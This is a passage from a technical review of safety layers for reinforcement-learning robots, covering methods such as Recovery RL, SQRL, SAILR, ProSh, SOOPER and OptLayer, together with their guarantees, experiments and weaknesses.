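The unrolling layer did less well in a broader benchmark, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark added both layers to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the reward-only algorithm that CPO extends, and aimed for zero cost. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, followed by CPO and a variant of it, with the two safety layers last. The layers reduced costs on simple robots but did poorly on complicated ones. The linear layer worked well for a drone and a three-jointed arm, but it led to much higher costs on a four-legged robot with eight motors. The unrolling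 layer earned good rewards, but its safety was mediocre.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each group built the layer. Zhao and colleagues describe the gradient correction but not the penalty in the actor's objective. If they left the penalty out, their version resembles the correction-only agent, which also did badly on SpeedLimit. They also used an on-policy algorithm, while Zhang and colleagues used an off-policy one.

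### Making risky actions smaller

In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025) avoid the search by training a second network, the regulator, to correct the action. The regulator receives the state, the proposed action and the higher of two cost critics' estimates. It outputs a factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for each component of the action. The agent then executes the proposed action with each component multiplied by its factor.

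For an action with one component, the regulator learns by minimising

$$\beta\,Q_C(s,\rho a)-\nu\log\rho.$$

The first term rewards the regulator for reducing the estimated cost. The second term grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero, which prevents the regulator from stopping the robot altogether.

This objective contains no cost limit. At its minimum, $\rho$ times the slope of $Q_C$ with respect to $\rho$ equals $\nu/\beta$. The best settings on a simulated four-legged robot were $\beta=10$ and $\nu=0.0015$, so $\nu/\beta=0.00015$. With this ratio, in the earlier example where $Q_C=0.5a^2$ and the proposed speed is 0.6, the solution is $\rho\approx0.02$ and the robot almost stops. With the unrolling layer, which allows a cost of up to 0.1, it would drive at 0.4. The regulator leaves large actions unchanged only where the critic predicts that their size has almost no effect on cost.

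The design also assumes that smaller actions are safer, which is reasonable when the cost comes from excessive speed or torque. But scaling can't change the sign of an action. If the ship is heading for the wall and the actor proposes forward thrust, the regulator can at best reduce the thrust to zero, and the ship still coasts into the wall. If the actor proposes full reverse thrust, scaling it down weakens the braking.

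But the regulator limits the damage from some wrong slopes. If the critic wrongly estimates that higher speed lowers cost, the regulator's best choice is $\rho=1$. The robot then drives at the proposed 0.6, with a true cost of 0.18, instead of accelerating to 0.95.

Dawood and colleagues tested the regulator on five simulated running and swimming robots with a speed limit, using three random seeds, and measured the total cost over all of training. The 126-fold reduction they highlight comes from comparing a TD3 version of the regulator with the damped Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues on a two-legged walker. The Lagrangian method is on-policy, so it learns less from each step.

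A fairer comparison is with Safety Editor, an off-policy method in which one SAC agent modifies the actions of another. Safety Editor's total cost was between 1.16 and 24.78 times that of the TD3 regulator, depending on the robot. On the walker, however, Safety Editor had about half the cost of a SAC version of the regulator, though it earned less reward.

In a robustness test by Dawood and colleagues, the total cost without added noise was 6 after 100,000 steps, 199 after 500,000 and 412 after a million. Cost rose much more slowly in the first tenth of training than later. As with SpeedLimit, this may reflect the task more than the regulator, since a robot that can't yet run rarely breaks a speed limit. With the strongest noise in the robot's sensors and motors, the total after a million steps was 849.

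All five robot tasks suit the assumption that smaller actions are safer. Two further tests suit it less obviously. The agent controlled a chemical reactor in one and blood sugar in the other, using injections of insulin and glucagon, where too small a dose can also be dangerous. The regulator had the best balance of reward and cost on both. Dawood and colleagues nevertheless leave costs that don't depend on action size to future work.

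### Predicting a fall within half a second

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* makes the estimate easier to learn by limiting it to the near future. Its critic predicts whether a walking robot will stay on its feet for the next $H$ steps. Each training label comes directly from a recorded run and is 1 if the robot didn't fall within $H$ steps and 0 if it did. The critic therefore learns mainly from observed outcomes, and an error in one state's estimate doesn't become another state's label. However, it doesn't learn about dangers more than $H$ steps away.

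Falls become rare as the robot improves, so the method stores safe and unsafe examples separately and draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. This keeps old falls in the training data and also biases the critic towards caution. Five critics make separate predictions, and the method averages the two lowest, which are the most pessimistic.

The layer limits how quickly the safety score $h$ may fall. At each step, the score can lose at most half of its margin above 0.5. If the last score was 0.9, the margin is 0.4 and the next score must be at least 0.7. Writing $h_{\min}$ for this minimum, $\mu$ for the proposed action and $q$ for the slope of $h$ at $\mu$, the corrected action is

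$$a^*=\mu+\frac{\big[h_{\min}-h(s,\mu)\big]^+}{\|q\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s}\;q,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions and $\lambda_s=1000$. Suppose the proposed action is 0.6, its score is 0.6 and the slope is −0.5. Ignoring the uncertainty term, the change is $(0.1/0.25)\times(-0.5)=-0.2$, so the executed action is 0.4.

The correction has a closed form because the layer uses a linear approximation of the critic around the proposed action. This takes much less computation than a search but is less accurate for large corrections, so the training objective also moves the policy towards the corrected actions. If the critic's slope had the wrong sign, the layer would still move the action in the wrong direction.

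The uncertainty term weakens the correction when the critics' estimates differ, but at the published setting the effect is usually tiny. With $\sigma=0.1$, the term adds 0.00001 to the denominator, which shrinks the correction by 0.1% if the slope has length 0.1. The correction is halved only when the slope falls to about 0.003, so in practice the term matters mostly when the critics' estimates barely change with the action.

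The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground with PPO. The researchers then tested it on flat and uneven ground while disturbing its actions or pushing it. Across these tests, the robot completed more episodes with the long-run cost correction than with PPO alone or PPO with a learned one-step safety layer. The results are evidence of robustness after training, but they don't include the number of falls during training, so they can't establish whether the correction protects the robot early on.

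The critic also gave earlier warnings than a fall predictor from previous work. When pushes made the robot fall on flat ground, the warning came an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before the fall, compared with 12 steps for the older predictor. The reliability of the warnings is less clear because the reported figures conflict. On flat ground, the critic reportedly missed 8% of unsafe episodes and raised false alarms in 7% of safe ones. Those rates imply an accuracy above 92%, but the reported accuracy is 62%.

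The researchers compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. With a horizon of 1, the layer often reacted too late to strong disturbances. With 50, the critic was harder to train, and the layer became so cautious that it reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall, although the published list of settings gives 5.

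## Handing control to a backup policy

A safety layer that adjusts an action uses the slope of the critic's cost estimate to choose which way to move it, and that slope can be wrong even when the estimate for the proposed action is right. Other layers either let the proposed action through unchanged or replace it with a backup policy's action. They need a risk estimate only for the proposed action, but they also need a backup policy that can take over. A wrong slope can still cause harm if the backup policy learns from the critic.

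### The switching rule and its two errors

The basic rule compares the estimated risk of the proposed action with a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_C(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\epsilon,\\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a collision sets the robot back 100 steps, while braking and turning away sets it back 5. If the layer allows an action with collision probability $p$, the average loss is $100p$ steps. If braking is perfectly safe, the two choices are equally good at $p=0.05$, so 0.05 is the best threshold for a critic that makes no errors.

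In a false alarm, the critic estimates that a low-risk action is above the threshold. If the true risk is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.08, the robot gives up 5 steps to avoid an average loss of 1. In a missed alarm, the true risk might be 0.60 and the estimate 0.03. The robot then loses an average of 60 steps to save 5. The net loss of 55 steps from this missed alarm is about fourteen times the net loss of 4 from the false one, which is a reason to set the threshold below 0.05 when the estimates are noisy.

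But false alarms are more likely to persist, because the robot collects no data about an action it doesn't take. If the layer always brakes at the only doorway to the target, the robot never completes its task.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores cost, while the recovery policy minimises estimated risk and ignores reward. A violation ends the episode, so the critic's target is

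$$c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_C(s',a').$$

The data come from the two policies acting together, so the critic estimates the risk for a robot that has the layer switched on.

The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is far lower than the usual 0.99. It ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 across tasks, with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. In a maze task, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so an unavoidable collision two steps away has an estimated risk of 0.25 and triggers the recovery policy, while one three steps away has a risk of 0.125 and doesn't. Across all the tasks, the settings allow between two and eight steps of warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when the discount was too high, the risk estimates spread so far from the obstacles that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

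Both the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations before the task begins. For the navigation tasks, the researchers repeatedly placed the agent at a random position and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with a real robot, they recorded 6,000 steps, including 649 violations. As with the linear layer's pretraining, the published violation counts exclude these violations, although a person could supervise the data collection.

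In a simulated task called Object Extraction, where a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, Recovery RL did much worse without this pretraining. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining did far less harm. The full pretraining dataset had 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained only about 18 of them.

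The critic's design suggests one reason why pretraining is so important. It ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and maps zero to 0.5. An untrained critic therefore estimates a risk of about 0.5 for every action, which is above all the thresholds used. Unlike critics without a sigmoid, which usually start near zero and approve every action, this one would reject every action and hand control to a recovery policy that was also untrained.

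Recovery RL trains the task policy on the action it proposed, and the critic and recovery policy on the action that was executed. Suppose the task policy proposes full speed towards a wall and the recovery policy reverses instead. The critic and recovery policy learn from reversing and its cost of 0. If the proposal were stored with that cost, the critic would learn that driving at the wall is safe. The task policy's proposal is stored with the reward and next state that followed, so the task policy can learn that proposing full speed at this spot takes the robot backwards. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action for the task policy as well, the gripper rarely succeeded.

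The recovery policy has two versions. One is a network that follows the slope of the risk estimate, so it is exposed to the same slope errors as a layer that adjusts actions. The other learns a model of the robot's movements, simulates many short action sequences and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. Both did well on the navigation tasks. On Object Extraction, the planning version clearly beat earlier methods, but the network version did not do nearly as well. The researchers suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic's risk estimates.

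### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, using ten random seeds. Every method that used a risk critic received the same pretraining data. The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method.

The ratio of successes to violations can be misleading. An agent with 100 successes and one violation scores 50.5, about the same as an agent with 1,000 successes and 19 violations. Avoiding that one violation would double the first agent's score to 101. The separate counts are more informative, and they also favour Recovery RL. On Object Extraction, the planning version had the most successes and the fewest violations, but in the variant with a moving obstacle it succeeded less often than the best alternative.

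The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Working from camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. Each method had only three runs, and Recovery RL was compared only with a Lagrangian method and an unprotected agent.

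For most tasks, the researchers also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The table gives the share of violations where it was.

| Task | Network version | Planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

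In the maze and the basic extraction task, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or couldn't prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the critic failed to detect the danger before every violation, so a better recovery policy wouldn't have helped. When the critic does detect danger in advance, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the layer could call a human supervisor instead of relying on a learned recovery policy.

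### Drawing another action from the same policy

SQRL, the method in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), filters actions without a second policy. It draws several actions from the agent's own policy, discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold, and chooses among the rest in proportion to the policy's probabilities. If none passes, it executes the action with the lowest estimated risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a conservative critic to filter actions in much the same way.

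This is simpler than training a recovery policy, but the replacement has to be an action the agent's policy might have proposed. If the policy almost always chooses full speed, nearly every draw will be full speed too. SQRL therefore also trains the policy with a Lagrangian penalty on estimated risk, which makes safe proposals more common.

SQRL trains the critic in a pretraining task where failures are tolerable, then uses it in a harder task. During pretraining, the layer favors actions just below the threshold because they give the most information about where the boundary lies. The critic learns mainly from recent runs. In older runs, an earlier policy may have followed a sensible action with reckless ones, and a critic trained on those runs will rate the sensible action as dangerous.

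Srinivasan and colleagues report that their critic was too pessimistic at the start of pretraining and rejected most safe actions. They therefore computed the critic's target using the next action the policy would take without the filter, although the theory calls for the filtered action.

SQRL was tested on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent crosses a narrow bridge between two lava pits or takes a long way round, while noise disturbs its movements. The SQRL agent fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts while learning the target task. In the second, a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as an agent with the same pretraining but no risk critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand turned a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the agent without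 a risk critic performed the task better.

These rates leave out failures during pretraining, which took 500,000 steps for the walking robot, the same number as in training on the target task. SQRL reduces overall harm only if those failures do little harm, for instance because they happen in simulation.

The theoretical guarantee states that every policy the agent tries in the target task has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. It relies on four assumptions:

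- The critic is exact for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The pretraining data cover every state and action in the target task.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions in their analysis but not in their experiments. The third assumption is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose, because a robot that learns to walk one-third faster will enter states it never entered at the lower speed. The second assumption excludes small risks.

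The Recovery RL experiments also used SQRL as a baseline, starting it from the same pretrained critic. At least in its planning version, Recovery RL had a higher ratio of successes to violations than SQRL on every task. This suggests that a separate policy makes better use of the same risk estimates, but the experiments tested only one implementation of each method.

### Comparing the proposed action with the backup

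A fixed threshold doesn't account for the backup's own risk. Suppose braking on a wet floor leads to a collision with probability 0.20, and the actor proposes a turn with a risk of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.05, the layer rejects the turn and brakes, which doubles the risk. In the earlier example, braking is worthwhile only if the proposed action is riskier than braking by more than 0.05.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, base their method, SAILR, on this comparison. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy $b$ acts from then on, and let $\hat Q(s,b)$ be the same estimate when the backup also chooses the first action. The backup takes over if

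$$\hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,b)>m,$$

where $m$ is the permitted margin. In a state where a crash is inevitable, both terms are equal and the layer does nothing. A fixed threshold would reject every action there, with no benefit.

The learner treats each intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. Its training data excludes the backup's steps. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then train the policy without a Lagrange multiplier, and the policy learns to avoid interventions as it would any other bad ending. The goal is a policy that stays safe after the designer removes the safety layer.

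The guarantee for training has a simple derivation if the estimates are exact. The failure probability with the layer equals the backup's own failure probability plus the extra risk added at each step, discounted and summed. An action that passes adds at most $m$, and a step on which the backup acts adds nothing on average. The discounted steps sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total can't exceed the backup's risk by more than $m/(1-\gamma)$. With inexact estimates, the bound becomes

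$$\text{failure probability}\;\le\;\hat Q(s_0,b)+\frac{m+\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

The number $\tau$ measures how far the estimates fall short of being consistently cautious. It is the smallest value for which $\hat Q(s,a)+\tau\ge c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q(s',b)]$ holds at every safe state and action.

The guarantee requires the backup policy to be safe from the starting state $s_0$, but not from every state. For example, a braking policy can't save a robot that is already moving too fast and too close to a wall. But the action that would bring the robot into that position raises $\hat Q$ from near 0 to near 1, so the layer blocks it.

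The guarantee requires a much more accurate estimate. If a learned estimate differs by up to $\delta$ from a consistently cautious one, $\tau$ can be as large as $(1+\gamma)\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this raises the bound by up to $199\delta$. To keep the increase below 0.05, the error must be below 0.00025 at every state and action. With an error of 0.005, the bound is close to 1 and excludes almost nothing. A margin of $m=0.01$ alone also adds 1 to the bound.

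Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay in a narrower region. The other was a half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, which had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They compared SAILR with CPO, with a Lagrangian method, and with a version of that method that uses a conservative critic. SAILR had far fewer violations than these baselines during training on both robots, and orders of magnitude fewer on the half-cheetah. Its final half-cheetah policies earned about as much reward as CPO's.

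SAILR started with knowledge that CPO and the Lagrangian method don't use. The circling robot had a backup policy that braked, and two of SAILR's three versions estimated risk by simulating the braking with a dynamics model. The cost used for these estimates also rose gradually as the robot approached the unsafe region. The results therefore show what a good backup and an informative cost signal can achieve together, but they are weaker evidence about a safety layer that has to learn both from collisions.

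One version for the half-cheetah replaced the risk estimate with a rule of thumb based on the predicted height after the next action. Training produced no violations, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without the safety layer. Wagener and colleagues suggest that in some states this rule rejected every available action. The penalty for intervention would then do little to steer the policy away from those states. For example, if running fast earns 50 units of reward before an unavoidable intervention subtracts 1, running fast still increases the total reward. The versions that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without the layer.

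### A budget for expected cost

The methods so far check one action at a time, which is too strict when the limit applies to average cost. Suppose a fast route has a cost of 1, a slow route has a cost of 0, and the limit is an average of 0.5. The best permitted policy takes each route half the time. A layer that rejects any action with a cost above 0.5 never allows the fast route.

ProSh (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) corrects the probabilities of actions instead. It adds a cost budget $x$ to the state, which is the expected future cost that the agent may still incur. The actor proposes a set of actions with their probabilities and assigns part of the budget to each. A backup critic estimates the lowest achievable future cost after each action, and the shield raises any assignment below that estimate.

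Let $T$ be the average budget that the proposal then requires, and $B$ the amount required by the backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost. If $T\le x$, the proposal passes. If even the backup action exceeds the budget, the agent takes the backup action anyway. In all other cases the shield mixes in the backup action with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{T-x}{T-B},$$

which brings the average down to exactly $x$. If the actor chooses the fast route with probability 0.9, then $T=0.9$, $B=0$, $x=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.44$. The fast route's probability falls to $0.9\times0.56=0.5$.

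After each step in a deterministic environment, ignoring the discount, the new budget is the amount assigned to the action minus the cost incurred. An agent that takes the fast route has no budget left afterwards. Its cost in that episode is 1, twice the limit, so ProSh controls only the average cost across episodes.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost of a shielded policy is at most

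$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget, $\gamma_c$ the discount for costs and $\Delta$ the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions. (The exact constants vary slightly between versions of the theorem.) The bound applies at every point in training, however the task policy changes. The backup critic also has a fixed target, because the lowest achievable cost doesn't depend on what the task policy currently does.

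The bound is useless when the critic is new. The experiments use $\gamma_c=0.995$, so the last term is $400\Delta$. With a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200. An untrained critic that outputs zero everywhere is wrong by about 1 wherever a contact has become unavoidable, so with a starting budget of 10 the bound is about 410. The bound drops below 200 only when the largest error is below 0.475, and it guarantees a cost no more than 1 above the budget only when that error is at most 0.0025. A single badly estimated action in a corner the robot has never visited is enough to break this condition.

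Exploration noise weakens the guarantee further. A second theorem covers an agent that follows some other policy with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 1%, the bound rises by about 134. In the experiments, the agent adds random noise to every action, so the theorem applies only if nearly every action is treated as arbitrary.

The measured results are much better than the bounds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained ProSh on six simulated tasks with three random seeds each. Every second or third episode, the backup policy took over at a random point, which gave the backup critic more data about that policy's behaviour. On two running robots with a speed limit, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout training, though speed limits are a weak test of early safety.

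On two tasks that involve circling inside a boundary, ProSh exceeded the cost limit during some initial steps, then stayed within it. On two navigation tasks, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it on at least one task. CPO earned more reward on both navigation tasks but kept exceeding the limit, while a version of Saute RL stayed safe on both but earned almost no reward. A safety margin that shrinks as the critic becomes more accurate would suit the first steps of training, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave this to future work.

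### When no safe action remains

A dead end is a state from which every action eventually leads to a violation. No backup policy can prevent a violation once the agent is in one, so the safety layer has to act earlier. Recovery RL's short horizon makes this difficult for fast or heavy machines.

At 2 units per second, the ship from the earlier examples needs 2 units of distance to stop. Recovery RL's longest lookahead comes from a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.25. With these settings, the layer intervenes only when a collision that is certain to happen is at most eight steps away. The ship covers 1.6 units in eight steps of 0.1 seconds, so braking starts too late even if the critic is exact and the recovery policy is perfect. A violation like this would count in the table above as one with the recovery policy already in control.

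A higher discount factor gives earlier warnings but requires the critic to learn about more distant consequences. *Model predictive shielding* instead gives the backup a specific target state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses a recovery policy, which may be learned through reinforcement learning, to drive the robot towards a resting state such as standing still. A simple feedback controller then holds it there. The designer has to know such a resting state, and a walking robot in mid-stride may not be able to reach one.

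### Stalemate and excessive caution

Two policies with opposite goals can also block each other. Suppose the layer intervenes whenever the robot is about to move within 30 centimetres of a wall, and the target lies just inside that limit. The task policy drives the robot forward, the recovery policy backs it away, and this repeats until the episode ends, with no violation but no progress either. The car with Recovery RL also often got stuck in the junction tests by Li, Yu and colleagues.

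Storing the proposed action helps the task policy learn that pushing forward achieves nothing, so it can look for another route. But the critic and the recovery policy keep learning, so the result of the same proposal can change from one day of training to the next, or even within an episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that standard results about learning apply to the task policy only if the layer stays fixed after pretraining. SAILR ends the learner's episode at the first intervention, so the back-and-forth doesn't reach the learner, but an agent that triggers the layer early collects only a few usable steps per attempt.

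If the layer blocks actions that the best policy takes, the agent can't learn that policy. Wagener and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let $P$ be the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the layer. Apart from training error, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most $2P/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. The loss is at most 20 if $P=0.1$, but if $P=0.5$ the bound is 100, which doesn't rule out losing the entire reward.

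A designer can partly control this loss by choosing the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2 on the bridge between the lava pits, under stronger noise than in their main test. The agent took the long way round at 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. The better threshold depends on how bad a fall is compared with a longer journey.

A critic that overestimates risk in some places and underestimates it in others needs new data from the task itself, because changing the threshold doesn't correct these errors. Srinivasan and colleagues kept training the critic while the four-legged robot learned to walk faster. The robot earned much more reward than with a frozen critic, which they attribute to less pessimistic estimates.

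## Covering the period before the estimates can be trusted

A critic improves with data from the task, but there is none at the start of training. The most useful data comes from accidents, because a safety layer needs examples of what leads to collisions in order to prevent them, and an agent that gathers those examples by trial and error has to collide. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, see this as the basic problem with model-free methods, since the agent must learn safety from its interactions and the first ones may be unsafe.

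Designers have several ways around this. They differ in what they need and in where the remaining violations happen.

| Approach | What it needs | Where the violations happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Nothing beyond the task itself | On the real robot, in the first part of training |
| Pretraining on logs | Records that include failures | In the past, on the system that produced the logs |
| Pretraining in simulation or on another task | A simulator or task close to the real one | During pretraining, and later wherever the real task differs |
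| Prior knowledge | A model of how actions affect safety | Wherever the model or the sensors are wrong |

### Waiting before switching the layer on

*SafeRL-Kit* trains the linear layer and Recovery RL's critic from the first step but leaves both inactive during a warm-up, the first 20% of training, to avoid "meaningless, inaccurate corrections". Training on its driving task lasts one million steps, so the car drives without protection for 200,000 steps, or at least 200 episodes. In the later six-task comparison, an unprotected driving agent incurred a cost on an average of 6.22% of steps. At that rate, the car would incur a cost on about 12,400 steps before the layer corrected anything.

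The warm-up may explain much of the layers' poor record on the other task, where a simulated race car has to stay under a speed limit during 500,000 steps of training. With the linear layer, the car's cost rate was 0.33. An unprotected car eventually speeds at almost every step. If it did so throughout the 100,000-step warm-up, the warm-up would account for 0.20 of the 0.33. The other 0.13 would come from the remaining 400,000 steps, which would mean the car broke the limit on about 16% of steps while the layer was active. This is consistent with the reported episode cost of 76.3 in 500 steps, or 15%. The warm-up's share could be smaller, since a car that hasn't yet learned to drive fast breaks the limit less often.

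Setting the warm-up to a fixed fraction of the run is also odd, because doubling the run's length doubles the unprotected period even though the critic needs no more data than before.

A better rule would switch the layer on once it does more good than harm. The designer can run the layer during the warm-up without letting it change any actions, record when it would have intervened, and then check how many violations it would have flagged in time. This test still requires the agent to commit violations. The layer has to flag 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it flags at least 90% of them, since $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$. The critic must not have trained on those 29 violations, or the test is only weak evidence of how well the layer flags new ones.

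Flagging a danger doesn't show that the layer's correction would have helped, because the robot executed the proposed action instead. The designer could test the correction by applying it on a random half of the flagged steps and comparing the costs that follow in each half. An inaccurate layer can pass this test because it only has to do better than an almost random agent, but a layer with a wrong slope can still fail.

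*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence on how much data is enough. Its method learns a model of the environment's transition probabilities during training and periodically rebuilds the safety layer from it. The model changed most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes. In most environments, the agent had about as many violations as one whose layer used the true probabilities. A designer might therefore switch a layer on when its model stops changing much, but stability alone is weak evidence that the estimates are reliable, because a critic that outputs zero everywhere may also hardly change.

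### What pretraining data must contain

Pretraining moves the early violations out of the main task. The methods described earlier pretrain on different data: random actions for the linear layer, recorded violations for Recovery RL and an easier task for SQRL. Old logs are easier to obtain than any of these, but they may lack the most important examples.

*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to output limits on the action in each state. It labels an action positive if the agent can still recover afterwards and negative if failure has become inevitable. For example, accelerating after a car has passed its minimum braking distance is labelled negative. The crash comes later, so the log has to continue until then for the action to be labelled.

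The training loss shows why both kinds of example are necessary. With one action component and a single limit $a\le h$, the loss is $\max(0,\,a-h)$ for a positive example and $\max(0,\,h-a)$ for a negative one. Suppose accelerations of −2 and −1 are positive and 1 and 2 are negative. Any $h$ between −1 and 1 gives a loss of zero. With only the positive examples, the loss is also zero at $h=100$, where the layer permits everything, and with only the negative ones it is zero at $h=-100$, where the layer forbids everything. A layer that never intervenes would therefore fit the logs of a careful operator who never came close to an accident.

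When no demonstrations exist, Pham and colleagues collect both kinds of example from parallel reinforcement learning runs. The agent still has to fail, but it can do so in a simulator.

### When the real task differs

A simulator can supply any number of failures, but the real robot may behave differently. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer can bound this difference. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a backup policy that meets the cost limit $d$ for every robot whose behaviour lies within that bound. This policy may be slow and cautious, and may come from a simulator or from stored data.

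During training, the backup policy takes over when

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_C(s_t,a_t)\;\ge\;d.$$

The method adds the cost so far in the episode to $Q_C$ and compares the total with a limit. $Q_C$ estimates the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy acts from then on. At every predicted step, the method adds a penalty $\lambda\|\sigma\|$ to the cost, where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of a learned model of the robot. Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 6 and the model predicts 2 more. The total is 8, so the proposed action passes. If the robot is in an unfamiliar corner and the penalties add 3, the total is 11 and the backup policy takes over.

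A lack of data therefore makes SOOPER more cautious, whereas an ordinary cost critic with near-zero outputs lets every action through. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the backup policy is safe, that the uncertainty estimates cover the true behaviour, and that the designer knows how quickly the dynamics and costs can change from one state to the next. If the real floor is more slippery than the uncertainty estimates allow, the guarantee fails from the first episode.

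The guarantee also requires a very large penalty. The theorem sets

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of state components, $\beta$ scales the confidence interval, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the random noise in the robot's movement and $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost per step. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n=4$, $\beta=1$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 2,970. An uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds about 3 to the cost of each step, although no real step can cost more than 1. With this setting, the backup policy would do most of the driving until the model was extremely accurate. Wendl and colleagues nevertheless report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than other methods on standard simulated tasks, and they also tested it on real hardware.

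A pretrained backup policy can also fail because the agent hands over control in states the policy was not trained to handle. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a backup policy to steady a simulated four-legged robot called Ant from random starting positions. They then replayed the policy from the states in which two different agents had lost their balance. It kept the robot from falling in 91.3% of cases for one agent and 70.4% for the other, so its success rate depended on which agent handed over control. This comparison used one training run per agent.

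A bad enough backup policy is worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues found that training a two-legged robot with weak backup policies led to about three times as many falls as training without a backup. The reward a backup policy earned in its own training did not predict this increase. A better predictor was how often the policy saved the robot from states in which it would otherwise have fallen. The researchers recommend measuring this before the main training begins.

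### Constraints from known physics

For some hazards, a designer can write down the constraints without accident data. *OptLayer* did this for an industrial robot arm with six joints. Its quadratic program replaces the proposed action with the closest one that satisfies 36 limits on joint positions, speeds and torques and 20 rules against collisions. The joint limits come automatically from the manufacturer's description of the robot. For the collision rules, the researchers drew a simple convex shape around each part of the arm so that the software could compute distances quickly.

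Each collision rule limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. If $\ell$ is the distance and $\dot \ell$ its rate of change, the rule is

$$\dot \ell\;\ge\;-\xi\,\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}\qquad\text{whenever } \ell\le \ell_{\max}.$$

For example, if $\xi=0.4$ metres per second, $\ell_{\min}=5$ centimetres and $\ell_{\max}=25$ centimetres, the arm may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second at a distance of 15 centimetres, and at up to 0.04 at 7 centimetres. At 5 centimetres it may not come closer, and below that it must back away.

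The simulated arm had no collisions in 7,000 training episodes, while an arm without the layer never learned to avoid the obstacle reliably. The layer added about 4 milliseconds to each step. The researchers then trained a real arm from scratch to reach a fixed target beside a cake, and it did not touch the cake in six hours of training. But the rules depend on accurate distance measurements, and the researchers warn that errors in a vision system or in the model of the robot can make the rules less reliable.

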